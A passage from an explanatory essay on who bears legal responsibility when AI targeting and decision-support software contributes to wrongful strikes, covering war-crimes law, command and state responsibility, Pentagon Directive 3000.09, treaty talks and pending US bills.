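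Breaking the duty of precaution is not by itself a war crime. Marta Bo, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, explains in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that the crime of attacking civilians requires a wilful attack, but gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. A reckless person knowingly takes a serious risk. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for this crime. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough there. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member of that court.

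A recommendation that looks sound makes awareness of the risk hard to prove. If, as assumed earlier, one fixed site in 500 has become civilian without anyone noticing, an officer looking at one unflagged target faces a risk of 0.2 per cent, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that she consciously accepted a serious danger to civilians. A commander who approves a list of 1,000 such targets faces an 86 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. He knows that errors are likely but not where they are, and criminal law deals badly with that kind of knowledge. It deals better with specific warnings, which is why the reports that commanders at Central Command set aside alerts about old intelligence matter so much. Even before those reports appeared, Bo thought the failures at Minab were too plain for a defence of innocent mistake.

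American practice has been more lenient. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. US Central Command ruled out a war crime because it concluded that those involved had not known the building was a hospital. It disciplined 16 people without criminal charges. Negligence is enough for the lesser military offence of dereliction of duty. That charge would fit an officer who skipped a check better than a war-crimes charge would, but only if the check was required.

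Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes by her subordinates if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only when a person has committed a crime, and a program cannot commit one. If the analyst and the approving officer in the truck case made honest mistakes, the commander is not liable under this rule. Prosecutors would have to show that she was reckless herself.

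A state can be responsible for an error even when no individual is found guilty. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even when they exceed their orders, and owes reparation for unlawful harm. The difficulty is finding a court. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Relatives also sued in American courts, and the defendants included companies that had worked on the Aegis system. The relatives lost because the law shields combat activities from such claims. The families now suing in Tehran may win a judgment there but be unable to collect.

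Planners can choose which data a targeting platform draws on. Bo also holds that feeding it old data would itself breach the duty of precaution, because the platform can flag a record's age and prompt further checks. On this view, the table should include whoever configured the platform too.

### Directive 3000.09 and what it leaves out

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

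The directive does not specify what level of human judgment is appropriate. E-International Relations cites a Congressional Research Service report that found the wording deliberately flexible, since the appropriate level differs between a missile defence system and a drone. The directive also does not require a person to approve each shot.

Sources disagree about whether the directive is still in force. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the Pentagon's AI memo of January 2026 "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. But *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still treated the directive as the department's policy in June, and members of the House have since proposed to update it. Most likely, the directive stands while the department's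 leaders press for speed. The letter also argues that federal law does not clearly require human control, and a defence secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress.

For headquarters software, the directive's scope matters more than its wording, because it covers only weapons. It mentions functions such as pointing out and ranking possible targets, but only as parts of a semi-autonomous weapon whose operator selects the target. If a separate platform nominates a target to a staff, whose officers then assign an ordinary bomber, no autonomous weapon is involved. The truck case would satisfy the directive because a person selected the target, however much the software had shaped the selection.

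A non-binding 2021 Pentagon memo on "responsible AI" covers a wider range of software, and its six tenets include verification and real-time monitoring. KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, though the sample was small and some projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February.

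### The Red Cross and the United Nations

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target human beings directly. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, the duration and area of use, and use where civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off. In 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The committee has not sought a similar ban on decision-support systems, but it insists that legal duties belong to people, who cannot hand them to a machine.

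A group of government experts has held talks on a treaty for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so one determined state can block an agreement. The group's draft combines prohibitions and regulations, a structure Bonnie Docherty called a valuable framework in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September. The draft concerns weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and would not change Maven.

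A newer set of UN talks covers military AI more broadly. General Assembly resolution 80/58, of December 2025, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where decision support could come up. Human Rights Watch used them to call for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states have rules for testing, transparency and human control. Governments that see such software as an advantage are unlikely to accept a moratorium. A narrower rule on how to review the targets a machine nominates would have a better chance, but the talks have not produced one so far.

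### Assigning duties in advance

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, including experts from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Witnesses testified that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Most of the witnesses came from advocacy groups and research institutes, so the hearing did not test this claim against the experience of officers who approve targets. The review-time table supports the claim, at least for a busy day.

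Three senators have asked for inquiries by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, their letter mentions Minab and an operation to intercept a target, which was aborted after Special Operations Command Pacific had circulated intelligence that allegedly contained false AI-generated statements. The senators relied on public reports, and nobody has independently established either failure. If the account of the aborted operation is accurate, someone stopped it in time.

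Just Security compares several bills that would name the responsible people before anything goes wrong. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would make a named commander legally responsible for every engagement or "class of engagements". Senator Mark Kelly's would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs.

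Naming a commander closes the gap on paper, because someone always has to answer. It could also create a crumple zone by statute. A "class of engagements" might cover a whole month of strikes, and the named commander might have no say over the number of reviewers or the age of the data. The duty would be fairer if the law also let her slow down the target list. Gillibrand's rule on anomalous outputs is the most relevant to novel situations, but it depends on the software flagging the anomaly, and the detector in the truck case reported 94 per cent confidence.

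The Senate's version of the annual defence bill adopts parts of these proposals. It covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and would require training in how to question and override the software. Section 1524 of the House version would address the omission described above by extending Directive 3000.09 to systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Neither version is law. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published on 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint version, with little time left before control of both chambers changes.

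The essay in War on the Rocks would specify which judgments people must make, as well as who is responsible. It cites British doctrine, in which a legal adviser answers whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser answers whether it should. A lawful strike on a commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire may be a serious mistake, and no rule settles whether to go ahead. The essay urges allied governments to agree now on which of these judgments stay with people, and to use AI to challenge AI recommendations. It also insists that investigators be able to audit the software. Reviewers of the 2021 Kabul strike could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, but that would be impossible if no one could trace how software had chosen the target.

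### Does novelty excuse an error?

The commander in the truck case could fairly argue that he had no reason to expect farmers in green trucks, since nobody had foreseen the sale. He would have a poor defence for expecting no change at all, because anyone who fields a detector knows that it learned from past images and that wars change what those images mean. He did not need to predict which change would come in order to decide where the detector was safe to use, who would watch its results, and when to switch it off.

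Pressed too far, this argument would make commanders guilty of every error, since something unexpected happens in every operation. A staff without the software also makes mistakes. Suppose it strikes the wrong target 4 times in every 1,000 strikes. With the software, it does so 2 times in ordinary months and 12 times in the one month out of ten when something changes that the software cannot represent. At 1,000 strikes a month, the average with the software is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 wrong strikes a month, compared with 4 without it. Deploying the software is defensible, even though some families are killed in the bad months because of it.

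Now suppose the headquarters checks what its strikes hit, notices the change after a week, and works without the tool for the rest of the month. The error rate is then 12 wrong strikes per thousand for a quarter of the month and 4 per thousand for the rest, so the bad month has 6 wrong strikes instead of 12. A commander who deployed the tool without such checks is to blame for the six additional wrong strikes, although he may have been right to deploy it.

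These numbers are invented, and a real commander would not know how bad the bad month will be, but sometimes he has a good indication. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow, while human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. After those tests, nobody who used the same version in a northern winter could claim to be surprised by its errors in snow. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow waivers for autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. This is a sensible test, provided that someone measures the rate in snow as well as in clear weather.

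A situation also becomes less novel when it recurs. The first strike on farm workers in an army truck may be excusable, but the second is much less so, provided that the force has examined what the first one hit. Without that examination, the second strike would also look like a surprise to headquarters. The tenets in the Pentagon's memo call for this kind of monitoring, but KIOS reports that three of the ten officials in the auditor's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.
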